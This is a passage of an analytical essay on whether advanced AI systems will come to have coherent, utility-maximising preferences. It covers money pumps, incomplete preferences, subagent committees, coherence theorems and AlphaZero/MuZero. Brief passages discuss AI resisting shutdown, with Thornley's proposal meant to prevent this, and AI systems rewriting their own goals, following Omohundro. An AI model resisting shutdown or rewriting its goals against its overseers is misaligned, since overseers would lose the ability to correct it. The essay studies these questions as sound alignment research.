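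This argument depends on two controversial principles. One is that only the options still open should affect a choice, so an agent can't reject an offer because of a plan it made earlier. The other is that preferences are irrational if they would force an agent into such a loss in even one possible situation, however unlikely. Gustafsson says he isn't trying to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects, and his conclusion about rationality may be correct even if no trader ever makes these offers. But pressure toward rationality can explain coherence only if inconsistency leads to worse results often enough for training, selection or self-correction to respond.

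### Options an agent can't rank

Gustafsson's money-pump argument against cyclic preferences doesn't assume completeness, but his arguments for transitivity, continuity, and the form of independence given above do. Much of the case for expected utility therefore depends on completeness.

Thornley argues that having to choose between X and Y doesn't guarantee that an agent's preferences are complete, because its choice might be arbitrary. There are two ways to have no strict preference. An agent that is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever one gets an extra dollar. But someone who prefers neither a Fabergé egg nor their long-lost wedding album may still prefer neither when a dollar is added to the egg. In that case, rather than being indifferent, the person has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, where neither X ≽ Y nor Y ≽ X holds.

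One commenter thought such gaps make no sense in principle, because an agent that is only roughly indifferent will also ignore a small enough improvement. The test does need further assumptions about rational preference. In *Small amendment arguments*, Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) derive exact conditions under which such tests reveal incompleteness. They also find that the tests need not show any problem for rational choice, and arguably show one only if the preferences are complete.

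The agent prefers the egg (A) to the same egg with a dollar less (A−), but has a gap between A and the album (B), and another between A− and B. No utility function represents these preferences. If we treated the gaps as ties, A and A− would both have the same utility as B, and therefore as each other, but the agent prefers A to A−.

Suppose the agent owns the egg (A), and a trader offers to swap it for the album. The agent doesn't prefer the egg to the album, so it may accept. The trader then offers to return the egg in exchange for the album and a dollar. The agent doesn't prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar (A−), so it may accept again. It then has A−, although it could have kept A. This is a dominated strategy, and the agent may follow it even if it knew about both offers in advance.

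But its preferences allow it to refuse either offer, and Thornley proposes a rule that prevents the loss: if the agent has turned down some option X, it won't later choose anything it strictly disprefers to X. The agent turned down A when it swapped the egg for the album, so it won't take A− and keeps the album.

Thornley proves that the rule never makes the agent choose against its own preferences, assuming that its strict preferences are transitive and that it knows which offers are coming and reasons backwards from them. Suppose the agent turned down X, and its options now are Y, which it likes less than X, and Z. The rule excludes Y. This would go against the agent's preferences only if it liked Z less than Y, and by transitivity it would then like Z less than X too. An agent with foresight would have seen that both later options were worse than X and taken X, so this situation can't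 arise.

A critic replied that decision theory is about outward behaviour, and that this agent behaves as if it values the egg and the album equally. That is true of a single run. But if we restart the agent many times and offer it different pairs, it sometimes takes B over A, sometimes takes A− over B, and never takes A− over A. Valuing the egg and the album equally can't explain all three choices.

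### Gustafsson's pump against gaps

Gustafsson wants a money pump that forces the loss on an agent with gaps in its preferences. He argues that if an agent gives up A for B and then B for A−, the first trade is the mistake. By the second trade, A is gone, so its loss is a sunk cost, and the agent doesn't prefer B to A−. He concludes that, as a precaution, an agent shouldn't give up an option if it might then end up with a worse version of that option and can't end up with anything it prefers to it.

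An agent that follows this rule keeps the egg in the example above, but Gustafsson also describes a longer series of offers. A−− is the egg with two dollars less, and B− is the album with one dollar less. The agent can't rank any version of the egg against any version of the album. It starts with A, and as before, accepting an offer ends the trading.

1. Take A−.
2. Take A−−.
3. Take B.
4. Take B−.

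At offer 4 the agent may either take B− or keep A, since it prefers neither. Refusing offer 3 could therefore leave it with B−, which is worse than B, and couldn't get it anything it prefers to B, so by precaution it accepts offer 3. At offer 2 the agent may then choose either A−− now or B later. Refusing offer 1 could leave it with A−−, which is worse than A−, and couldn't get it anything it prefers to A−. It therefore accepts offer 1 and pays a dollar for an egg it already owned.

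Thornley's rule blocks this pump as well. An agent that has refused B at offer 3 won't take B− at offer 4, and one that has refused A− at offer 1 won't take A−− at offer 2. An agent that follows the rule can refuse offer 1 knowing that it will finish with A or B.

Gustafsson discusses a similar rule, the Conservative Approach, under which an agent follows the plan it has adopted unless it comes to prefer not to. He accepts that his pump would fail if rationality required this, but he doesn't think it does. At offer 4, B is no longer available, and he sees nothing irrational in taking B−, which the agent doesn't like any less than A. A critic of the pump found Gustafsson's precaution unintuitive, since the agent could keep A throughout.

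Both sides could be right, because Gustafsson asks what rationality requires and Thornley asks what advanced AI systems will do. An engineer can build an agent that follows Thornley's rule without first showing that breaking the rule would be irrational. The agent needs a record of the options it has turned down. In this case, its memory and choice rule, which are parts of its architecture, prevent the loss while the gaps in its preferences remain.

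### Do the gaps last?

Thornley hopes to train agents with incomplete preferences so that they don't resist being shut down. That would be a poor plan if such agents were bad at pursuing goals, or if their preferences became complete over time. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* contains proofs relevant to both worries.

Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss and it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain when its preferences leave it free to choose. His rule resembles Thornley's but applies to whole plans. At each point, the agent considers the plans that are still available and acceptable to it, and picks any that wasn't strictly worse than another such plan at an earlier point. He proves that agents with preference gaps who follow this rule and reason backwards are invulnerable even when chance affects the results,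 including in unusual problems where the probability of an event depends on what the agent plans to do after it. His proof for agents that look ahead and start on their favourite plan excludes those problems.

Petersen then asks whether such an agent ends up behaving as if its preferences were complete, which he calls the trammelling concern. He imagines a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will end up. Petersen doesn't count this as behaving as if its preferences were complete, because both plans were open to the mule at the start and it picked one arbitrarily.

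That argument doesn't cover options the agent never imagined, so he treats some of those cases separately. If the agent doesn't know the structure of its decision problem but no new options appear, its behaviour fills in none of the missing comparisons. If new options do appear, the number of mutually incomparable options limits how many comparisons its behaviour can fill in. Some sets of options stay unranked however many choices the agent faces.

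A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the proposal merely moves all the trammelling to the first moment, when the agent commits to a plan. This fairly describes Petersen's mule after it starts walking. But if we started it again from the same place, it could go to the water instead, whereas a mule that really preferred hay would go to the hay every time.

### A committee with vetoes

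An agent may have incomplete preferences because of how it is put together. In *Why Subagents?*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth describes an agent that won't trade pepperoni pizza for mushroom pizza, or mushroom for pepperoni. It would trade either for a pizza with both toppings, and would trade plain cheese for any of the three. He models this agent as a committee of two. One member wants only pepperoni, the other wants only mushrooms, and each can veto any trade that leaves it worse off.

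We can write each pizza as a pair of utilities, one for each committee member: cheese is (0, 0), pepperoni is (1, 0), mushroom is (0, 1), and both toppings together are (1, 1). Moving from pepperoni to mushroom lowers the first number and moving back lowers the second, so someone vetoes either trade. No single utility function describes the committee, because it also refuses to trade pepperoni for a slightly better mushroom pizza.

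The committee can't be money-pumped either. Suppose both members also care about money. An accepted trade never makes either member worse off, so neither does a series of accepted trades. Ending up with the original pizza and less money would make both members worse off, so no series of accepted trades can lead there. In the egg and album example, such a committee would refuse the first swap, whereas an agent following Thornley's rule might accept it and refuse the second.

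Wentworth shows that a committee like this, with enough members, can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options. The number of members needed is the order dimension of the preferences, which is two for the pizzas. His argument leaves out uncertainty, but Nau gives a related result for uncertain choices in *The shape of incomplete preferences*. If we drop completeness from a standard set of axioms, a set of expected-utility functions can represent the preferences, instead of a single function. In general, each function may value the same result differently in different circumstances.

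Wentworth's main real-world example is a financial market. Traders reject deals that make them worse off, so a market is hard to exploit, but its behaviour depends on how wealth is distributed among them. Two markets with the same prices today can respond differently tomorrow if different traders have become rich in each. He treats the distribution of wealth as a hidden part of the market's state. The traders will never spontaneously give each other their wealth, so the market as a whole has no preference between distributions.

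This is the best theoretical case for the design explanation so far, because the committee's structure explains why it has no single utility function. A commenter pointed out that the result depends mostly on requiring unanimity, and that under other voting rules the same members could produce cyclic preferences. Wentworth agreed. But the result only shows that a committee would behave like the agent. A system could have the same preferences without being made of members, for example because it lacks information or the time to compute a full ranking.

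Four years later, Wentworth and David Lorell argued in *Why Not Subagents?* that the original essay was wrong to call such committees undominated. In their example, the two of them form a committee that has to share a pizza.

| Utility for | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. They could do better by signing a contract before trading starts, in which each gives up a veto with some probability.

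Suppose in every 100 rounds of trading, John would veto 20 moves from mushroom to anchovy and David would veto 40 from anchovy to pepperoni. Under the contract, John allows all 20 of his and David allows 20 of his. Ignoring any later trades, they end up with 20 fewer mushroom pizzas, 20 more pepperoni pizzas and the same number of anchovy pizzas. Each gains 20 points of utility in total. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a contract like this is available whenever a system prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either. They conclude that such systems have a reason to complete their preferences, and that only a utility maximiser has no such reason.

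If this is right, incompleteness is a disadvantage even though nobody can money-pump the committee, and pressure toward rationality could act on that disadvantage. But the essay lists several weak points in the argument. The argument assumes that the members agree about which offers to expect, and that they ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign the contract. The essay suggests that this combination could arise if a designer, evolution or training sets the preferences beforehand, in which case the pressure comes from outside the committee.

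Petersen disputes that agents with incomplete preferences play dominated strategies, and his proofs support him for agents that plan. The pizza committee loses out because it votes on each trade separately. An agent that compared whole plans could accept anchovy as a step towards pepperoni without deciding how anchovy ranks against the others. The argument from contracts therefore applies to systems that judge each step on its own and can change how they do so. It doesn't show that every capable agent will have complete preferences.

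### A theorem about final states

Wentworth and Lorell also proved a small theorem that doesn't involve trades or exploiters. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, an agent moves between states over a fixed number of steps, and each action leads to a definite next state. Only the final state has value. A policy chooses actions based only on the current state and step, and it is optimal if it always leads to the best final state within reach.

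Take a robot in a building with three rooms. At each of two steps it can stay where it is or move to any other room. Let v₁, v₂ and v₃ be the values of finishing in rooms 1, 2 and 3. Suppose its policy is always to stay put.

If the robot starts in room 1, it finishes there, although it could have reached either of the others. Staying put is optimal from room 1 only if v₁ ≥ v₂ and v₁ ≥ v₃. From room 2 it is optimal only if v₂ ≥ v₁ and v₂ ≥ v₃, and from room 3 only if v₃ ≥ v₁ and v₃ ≥ v₂. Together these conditions require

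v₁ = v₂ = v₃.

Staying put is therefore optimal only if it doesn't matter which room the robot ends up in, and in that case every other policy is optimal too.

Other policies pass the test. Going to room 1 from everywhere is optimal if the rooms' values are 1, 0 and 0. A robot that stays put in rooms 1 and 2 but leaves room 3 for room 1 is also coherent. Its choices require rooms 1 and 2 to have equal values but allow room 3 to be worth less, as with values of 1, 1 and 0. The general theorem is that a policy fails if and only if its inconsistent choices link all the final states in a chain of equalities like the one above. The result also holds approximately. If staying put always comes within a small amount ε of the best achievable value, then the values of the three rooms differ by at most ε.

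The proof works only if there is no reward before the end. Suppose the final values are 3, 2 and 1, and the robot also earns 3 points for each step on which it stays put. Starting in room 3, it gets 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 by never moving. If it moves, it can get at most 3 + 3 = 6, by going to room 1 and staying there for the remaining step. Starting in room 2, it gets 8 by staying and at most 6 by moving. In room 1, staying gives it both the highest final value and the reward for not moving. The same policy of never moving is now optimal, although the three rooms have different values. If the rewards along the way can be chosen freely, any policy can be made optimal in this manner, as Shah did with utility over histories.

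A policy can fail the test without making the agent worse off. For example, suppose one member of a two-person committee ranks the rooms 1, 2, 3 and the other ranks them 3, 2, 1. Every move makes one of them worse off, so the committee always stays put. Under Wentworth and Lorell's revealed-preference method, these choices show that the rooms have equal value. *Why Subagents?* would describe the committee as having a preferential gap between every pair of rooms. The theorem proves that the committee isn't maximising any single ranking of final rooms, but not that it would be better off if it were.

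A commenter objected that the theorem assumes most of what it is supposed to prove. Coherence theorems usually start with preferences and derive a utility function from them, but this one assumes that outcomes have utilities and is about whether the agent maximises them. The commenter also asked why we should expect a superintelligent system to maximise something we would recognise and worry about.

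Wentworth replied that he no longer relies on an argument about resources that humans recognise. He agrees that every system fits some utility function, but thinks that for most systems the function will mainly concern details nearby in time and space. A system that makes and carries out long-term plans has a large effect on things far away from it, so it must behave at least approximately as if it were maximising a utility function over those things. By contrast, the robot in the room example that earns points for staying put is pursuing something it gets immediately.

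The commenter agreed that long-range planners are more worrying, but thought that having preferences about a distant outcome was far from optimising it single-mindedly. They also pointed out that the distant outcome can still be described in different ways. In the rooms example, suppose the final state records where the robot began as well as where it finishes, and the robot would return to its first room if someone moved it. Its policy is then optimal for an agent that wants to finish where it started, with no reward along the way. Unless someone moved it, an observer would still see the robot stay in whichever room it started in.

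## When pressure toward coherence acts on a system

If an AI system stops making inconsistent choices because they lead to losses, some process has to register those losses and change the system, since a theorem about preferences doesn't change any system by itself. The process might be the system's own reasoning, its training, its developers' choices or the actions of its rivals.

### Four sources of pressure

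An agent may correct its own incoherence. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore drives in circles, wasting time and energy without ending up better off by their own standards. An AI system that could examine its own program might find such a cycle before acting on it. It would judge the loss by its own values, and predicting that loss would prompt the correction. Omohundro expects such a system to remove every irrationality it can fix without using too many resources.

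He also argues that almost all sufficiently powerful systems will converge on one architecture, whether engineers first build them from neural networks or theorem provers. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), he says this convergence leads systems to write down their utility functions explicitly and become more rational as they gain resources. If he is right, pressure eventually determines the design, which is the reverse of the design explanation. But his argument starts with a system that already has goals, can model itself and can rewrite its own program. He says even that system would be cautious about changing itself, because a change that subtly altered its goals could make it act badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its existence. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, denies that AI systems will be motivated to improve themselves.

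Training can remove inconsistency without the system detecting it. The essay *Agency and Coherence* quotes an example from Yudkowsky in which an agent trades five apples for something on Monday, trades that for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples. If the agent's reward depends on how many apples it has at the end, this sequence earns less reward than keeping the five apples, and training adjusts the weights to make it less likely. If a rater instead scored each trade separately and scored all three highly, the lost apple would have no effect on training.

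Developers are a third source of pressure toward coherence. *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* (Omohundro, 2013) uses the example of Israel's Iron Dome missile defence. Each interception uses two $50,000 missiles, while the incoming rocket may have cost a few hundred dollars and may be about to land in an empty field. Suppose the controller fires at a rocket expected to do $50,000 of damage and ignores one expected to do $150,000. If interceptions always worked, swapping those two decisions would prevent another $100,000 of damage with the same number of missiles. Designers who notice this will rewrite the controller or choose a better one, so the controller doesn't have to detect the mistake itself.

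Designers can't make such a system perfectly rational, because the calculation would take too long. For N time steps, with S possible inputs and A possible actions at each, Omohundro estimates that the straightforward method takes on the order of N × Sᴺ × Aᴺ operations. If N, S and A are all 10, that is about 10²¹ operations.

Developers also penalise some coherent behaviour. Grace imagines someone who refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and whose AI then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The AI may consistently prefer red balls on Tuesdays, but its owner still has good reason to change it. AI Impacts argues more generally that when an outside party corrects a system, that party wants the system to share its preferences, and a separate demand for coherence may add little to this.

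The last source is competition. An adversary who exploits an agent's errors takes money or other resources from it, and the agent may learn from the loss or run out of resources. *Agency and Coherence* describes how this could work without learning, using an imagined population of replicators with random reflexes. Some replicators keep undoing their own work. Those with consistent reflexes reach useful situations more reliably and leave more copies, and once they are common they can exploit the rest. Omohundro notes that markets and evolution act only on errors that competitors are exploiting at the time. Grace expects competition to favour consistency about the resources an agent needs to survive, without affecting its other preferences.

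*Agency and Coherence* says that most machine learning models face weaker pressure than this because they train alone, without rivals looking for their mistakes. It adds that even weak pressure can accumulate over long training. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* expects less coherent systems to struggle against more coherent ones in the market for AI products.

Consistency can also slow an agent down. A commenter on *Agency and Coherence* compared an agent that never makes an incoherent choice with one that makes them on 1% of steps but takes 1% less time per step. The faster agent's chance of completing a task without an error is 0.99 raised to the number of steps. This stays above one half for up to 68 steps, so the faster agent usually finishes first on tasks up to that length. The commenter acknowledged that the calculation changes once there are coherent agents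 around to exploit the errors.

### Yudkowsky's argument from optimisation

Yudkowsky's case for coherence doesn't depend on which process applies the pressure. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, lays it out in steps that amount to four premises:

1. Violations of coherence correspond to behaviour that leaves the agent worse off, or that some available alternative dominates.
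2. Optimisation that is strong and general enough removes such behaviour when a better alternative is cheap to compute.
3. Once it has done so, humans won't be able to predict any large violation in advance.
4. We should then reason about the agent as if it were coherent.

The entry supports the first premise with the taxi rides between San Francisco, San Jose and Berkeley, and with a version of the Allais paradox. Most people choose a guaranteed $1 million over a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also choose a 9% chance of $5 million over a 10% chance of $1 million. No utility function fits both choices, because the second pair of gambles is the first pair with only a 10% chance of getting to play.

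Suppose a switch is set to give this person a 10% chance of $1 million. They pay a cent to move it to the setting that gives a 9% chance of $5 million. Someone then rolls a ten-sided die. If it shows anything but a nine, they win nothing at either setting. If it shows a nine, their options are now a guaranteed $1 million or a 90% chance of $5 million, so they pay another cent to move the switch back. Leaving the switch alone would have saved them one cent, or two if the die showed a nine. As with the simple fruit swaps, a person who foresaw this could refuse to make the first payment. Agents with gaps in their preferences can also avoid such losses by planning, so the first premise does not hold for every violation of the axioms.

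The second premise requires only that incoherence show up as a loss, so no one needs to know what coherence is. A planner would prefer to keep the $150, reinforcement learning would reward keeping it, and natural selection would favour animals that wasted less. The entry acknowledges a loophole: some form of optimisation might be strong enough to produce a very capable agent and still miss a particular kind of incoherence. For that incoherence to last, the agent would also have to tolerate it in itself rather than remove it later.

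The third premise is about how coherent an agent appears, because perfect coherence would take more computation than any real agent has. Suppose we ask an agent how likely a mathematical claim is to be true, and later ask how likely it is that both the claim and a second statement are true. The second statement may suggest a proof of the claim, so the agent may give a higher probability the second time, even though two statements can't be more likely to be true together than either is alone. According to the entry, if humans can predict an error like this, the agent can also find it with little computation, and will remove it if it does enough damage. Harmless errors might remain, but nobody could use them to make the agent lose anything it valued.

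The entry makes an exception for powerful systems that weren't strongly optimised. Someone might run a fixed set of algorithms on enormous computing power and prevent the resulting system from modifying itself or building other agents. It could be very capable and still be incoherent in ways we could predict.

Unless we can measure optimisation without looking at coherence, this exception makes the argument hard to test, because a defender can say that any incoherent system wasn't optimised enough. Language models are a difficult case because developers optimise them intensively, but mainly to predict text and earn good ratings. That optimisation may not be general enough to remove cyclic preferences about whom to save in Moral Machine dilemmas.

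### Grace's four conditions

Grace and AI Impacts are more cautious about whether an incentive will have any effect. AI Impacts lists, roughly, four conditions for an entity to correct itself. It must be able to detect the inconsistency, face a realistic chance of loss large enough to make the problem a priority, be motivated by that prospect to become coherent, and be able to change its own preferences.

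The cycle among three people in GPT-OSS 20B's Moral Machine answers shows how hard these conditions are to meet. When each dilemma arrives in a separate conversation, a deployed model sees only one comparison at a time, so it can't detect the cycle. It could do so if all three answers were in the same conversation, or in notes that the surrounding software kept.

The model also loses nothing by answering these dilemmas inconsistently. A shopping agent that paid for three pointless swaps would lose its user's money, which matters to the agent only if it cares about the money or the user. Even a loss it cared about might not make it coherent. AI Impacts mentions that an agent with cyclic preferences might conclude that losing money is good, since each exchange that led to the loss was good. Grace isn't sure that a truly incoherent agent should, by its own standards, want to reform, though she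 guesses that many would.

The deployed model fails the last condition because its weights are fixed. At most it can write a rule, such as a fixed ranking of the three people, and consult it later. The rule works only while the software keeps supplying it to the model. Omohundro anticipated something like this when he suggested that a system unable to edit its own code might build another layer on top and edit that instead. So some systems built around a language model can correct themselves, even though the network inside them stays the same.

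Reinforcement learning can make a model more coherent by changing its weights, even if the model doesn't want anything. The training process doesn't need to recognise an inconsistency either, provided that inconsistent behaviour earns less reward. Scoring three dilemmas separately may not provide that signal, and if the raters disagree with each other, the scores may even reward cyclic choices. But if the model makes three fruit swaps in one episode and its reward is its final balance, going round in a circle lowers its reward by 30 cents. If other events move the balance by several dollars, training may need many episodes to pick up that difference.

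Training can also prevent the loss that circular preferences cause without removing the preferences themselves. A model might learn to refuse the third swap whenever someone offers it fruit, but still make circular choices about everything else. Experiments are needed to find out whether consistency spreads beyond the trained examples.

### Changing the odds

Shah constructs a utility function for any behaviour, which seems to imply that pressure toward coherence has no effect on behaviour. Grace replies that the construction shows only that coherence never reduces a behaviour's probability to zero. Pressure can still make some behaviours much rarer than others.

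In her example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It agrees to upgrade to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for something no better than what it had for $5. Suppose the program has one preference for the user to have a good membership and another for the user to keep their money, and it weighs these differently from one deal to the next. It then has reason to change, and its later choices will probably be different, even though an observer could explain the deals so far by saying that it wanted exactly this sequence or that it likes agreeing to things.

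Grace compares this to two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are still, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple settles the argument.

She also expects agents that reform to end up close to where they started, with less conflict among their preferences. The gym program would probably settle on one exchange rate between money and gym time, as the buyer of red balls would settle on about twelve blue ones. It would be far less likely to start preferring prices with large prime factors, although that preference could be just as coherent. The reformed program would also pursue its aims more effectively because it wastes less. Grace compares incoherence to a company that cycles through three chief executives, where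 one tries to expand into textiles and the next cuts everything outside the main business.

If she is right, pressure can explain why the program values money and gym time consistently, but not why the program started out caring about either. Pressure also doesn't fully determine the result of the reform. A cycle of A over B, B over C and C over A becomes a consistent ranking if any one of the three comparisons is reversed, and each reversal gives a different ranking. Grace says the outcome depends on what kind of things the agent's preferences are, what detects the problems and how it resolves them. All of these depend partly on design, which supports the mixed view, though the starting preferences could come from training as easily as from the network or the software around it.

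In their later exchange, Shah and Grace turned out to disagree less than it had seemed. Shah accepted that a system which already cares about something simple has reason to pursue it more coherently. He had been objecting to the inference from intelligence to goals. Grace thought that the pressure toward coherence probably disappears for systems with no goals, and that nobody knows how strong it is for systems that have them.

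### What it means to maximise utility

Ngo raised a different objection to Grace. He said he didn't know what it meant for a real agent to maximise expected utility, though he didn't say her claim was false. Shah had shown that defining it by behaviour alone lets every agent qualify. Grace avoids this by referring to preferences inside the agent, but she suggests that a preference is something that tends to produce actions favouring some outcomes over others in a range of circumstances. Ngo pointed out that this is again a definition by behaviour.

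Ngo compared utility to the health points of video game characters, who die when their points reach zero. He said that one could prove theorems about health points, which are obviously related to health, but that this wouldn't show that real people have them. A commenter replied that if doctors could use such theorems to treat the most urgent patients first, the theorems would be a great advance, even if nobody had defined "damage". Ngo agreed that this would be useful, but said that a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would understand livers less well as a result. He thinks that people who design AI around utility functions make the same mistake, because they neglect the concepts, instincts and desires that make up goals.

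Ngo's objection is strongest against predictions about the internal structure of advanced systems. It is weaker where a task has its own measure of loss. A trading program that finishes with $970 when it could have had $1,000 has done worse at its job, and training can penalize the $30 shortfall without anyone knowing whether the program has a utility function. But this only shows pressure on how the program trades, and a claim about its preferences in general would still have to answer the objection.

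### Values that stay in their contexts

Shard theory, proposed by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, offers another possible account of an agent's values. It describes them as learned influences on decisions, called shards, which become active in particular contexts and which reinforcement strengthens or weakens. DragonGod's *Contra "Strong Coherence"* (2023) uses this account to argue against the expectation that intelligent systems will come to maximise a single fixed utility function over states.

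The essay accepts some role for consistency. It quotes Turner's suggestion that utility is a measuring stick that helps someone who values dogs and diamonds make sensible plans. Such a person might compare costs to avoid wasting money that could have bought more of both. Pressure toward coherence removes this waste, but the person still values dogs and diamonds separately and needn't apply one utility function to them in every situation.

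DragonGod's main evidence comes from animals. Play, friendship and fear presumably helped the ancestors of today's mammals survive and reproduce, but mammals seem to value these things for their own sake. Natural selection rewarded one result, reproduction, and produced many values. This is good evidence that a process can optimise hard for a single measure without creating an agent with a single goal. It is weaker evidence about agents that can inspect and rewrite their own values, which no animal has been able to do to any great extent. DragonGod calls the whole argument low-confidence speculation and asks for experiments on which training environments select for coherence.

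A commenter argued that shard theory and coherence pressure are compatible. In the commenter's view, agents will resolve the conflicts they notice among things they care about, and their shards will interfere with each other less. But they won't want to become utility maximisers in every respect, because that would mean changing themselves in ways their existing preferences oppose. DragonGod asked another commenter whether they would take a pill that made them maximise a simple utility function.

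A third commenter answered that agents who refuse the pill could still build maximisers. DragonGod objected that nobody knows how to design such a sophisticated system, because people can so far only find them through search processes such as training. The commenter replied that the ability might come within a few years, since one can always put a mind inside a loop that evaluates plans, even if that is inefficient at first. This possibility matters for AI risk, but it doesn't show that pressure would merge the values of the agent doing the building.

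The two views make different predictions. If pressure merges an agent's values, the agent should trade dogs against diamonds at the same rate everywhere. If the agent's values stay tied to their contexts, it could use one rate throughout a shopping trip and another when planning a career. This second agent is incoherent only if the context isn't part of the outcome. If the context is part of the outcome, the agent has no internal pressure to change, like the agent that pays more for red balls on Tuesdays.

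### Becoming capable and becoming coherent

In 2026 one sceptic drew on human life to question whether developers who aim for capable systems will get coherent ones. People who want to be more capable try to earn money, make powerful friends or study useful subjects, while those who want to be more coherent go for long walks to think about what they have really wanted, take psychedelic drugs, or try something very different to see if they like it. Capability mostly requires knowledge of the world, whereas coherence requires an agent to know and change itself. An agent with limited computing power has to divide its effort between the two. The sceptic added that both people and language models acquire a tangle of habits long before they can reflect on them.

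Some replies disputed this picture of coherence. One commenter said that coherence mostly means not taking actions that get you less of everything you want, and that very capable people manage this most of the time without any soul-searching. Another commenter knew that if he took his phone to bed he would be on Twitter at midnight, which seemed stupid to him during the day, so he started leaving it outside his bedroom. This small practical step made him more consistent, and steps like it also make people more effective.

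Another reply was that tasks, rather than minds, require coherence. A system that carries out a long, complicated task has to keep its actions aimed at the same result, however it works inside. The sceptic found this more plausible, though not inevitable, and noted that it places the coherence in a particular run of the system rather than in the model's weights. Training on long tasks would then penalise a model for working against itself within one task, but the model could still act on conflicting preferences in separate tasks without losing reward.

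## Whether outcomes are built in or learned

Pressure toward coherence can act on a system only if something counts as a loss for it. In programs that play board games, the designers decide what counts. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, scores +1 for winning, 0 for drawing and −1 for losing, and nothing else about a game affects its score. Nobody writes a list like this for a language model. AlphaZero and its successor MuZero are old, but they make it easy to see what the designers fixed and what training supplied.

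### From AlphaZero to language-model agents

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave AlphaZero the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) or Go and let it learn by playing against itself. Its network takes a board position and produces a probability for each move, plus a single number v that estimates the game's result. A search procedure uses both to explore possible continuations. Training then moves v towards the actual result and the move probabilities towards those the search produced. They trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess can't play Go well. AlphaZero learned everything about good play from training, but the designers chose the three possible results (win, draw and loss) and their values.

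Those values also determine how AlphaZero treats risk. An even chance of winning or losing has an expected score of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, the same as a certain draw. Under football league scoring (3 points for a win, 1 for a draw, 0 for a loss), the gamble would be worth 1.5 points and the draw 1, so an agent trained on those points should prefer the gamble. The value of a draw matters in practice because AlphaZero drew 72 of its 100 chess games against Stockfish, a leading conventional program.

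Giving each position a single number also rules out cycles, for the same reason that no utilities fit the fruit cycle. Even an untrained network ranks positions transitively, though the ranking is arbitrary. This supports the design explanation, because the form of the output guarantees transitivity before the system has lost any games. But the guarantee covers only the network's estimates at one point in training, and AlphaZero's moves also depend on its search.

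But the architecture doesn't determine which outcomes AlphaZero prefers. Suppose engineers kept the network and the search procedure but scored every draw as −1, the same as a loss. Training would then no longer favor draws over losses, and AlphaZero would stop distinguishing between them. Its designers would still have made that choice, but through the training objective. Coherence pressure can't explain the change either, because both scoring systems are consistent. The example also counts against the mixed view, which holds that training orders outcomes but can't create or erase them.

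*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a system that plans without being given the rules. MuZero turns what it observes, such as a Go board or the screen of an Atari video game, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. From a hidden state and a possible action, it predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. From each hidden state, it also predicts which action to take (the policy) and how much reward will follow (the value). Training scores only the predictions of reward, policy and value. The hidden state doesn't have to match the true position or contain enough detail to redraw the screen. If the colour of the sky in a game never affects the points or the best move, the hidden state can leave it out.

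MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero at Go and beat the best earlier Atari system in 42 of 57 games. It learned which features of a situation matter for reward, but it did not choose the reward. The designers again supplied +1, 0 and −1 in board games, and the points in Atari came from the game. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), AlphaZero and MuZero differ mainly in where the model used in the search comes from. MuZero's internal distinctions do come from a kind of pressure, but it is pressure to predict accurately, and nothing in it penalises inconsistent preferences as such.

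A model-free agent learns what to do without building an explicit model of what will happen. In Q-learning, a common version, the agent stores a number Q(s, a) for each situation s and action a, which estimates the total future reward. After each step, it moves that number towards

r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward it just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is an action available there, and γ is a factor that makes later rewards count for less. If Q is 5, the action might bring five points for certain or an even chance of ten points or none. The agent treats these as equally good, and the number contains no record of which one it faces. Schrittwieser and colleagues tested the difference by retraining MuZero's network with Q-learning and removing the search. On the game Ms. Pacman, this version learned more slowly and reached a much lower final score.

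*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent planning agent in an artificial world with 20 states and five actions. The agent used between 500 and 10,000 steps of experience from random actions to estimate how likely each action was to lead from one state to another. It could then plan for different goals, such as reaching one state, taking a certain action there and ending up in another. Unlike AlphaZero, it had no permanent goal, so it could use the same estimates for whichever goal the researchers gave it. The designers fixed the states, the actions and the form of the goals, and the agent learned the probabilities from experience. Not every planner starts with a list of states. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says that models can represent different parts of the world at different levels of abstraction,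 depending on what helps with prediction and decisions.

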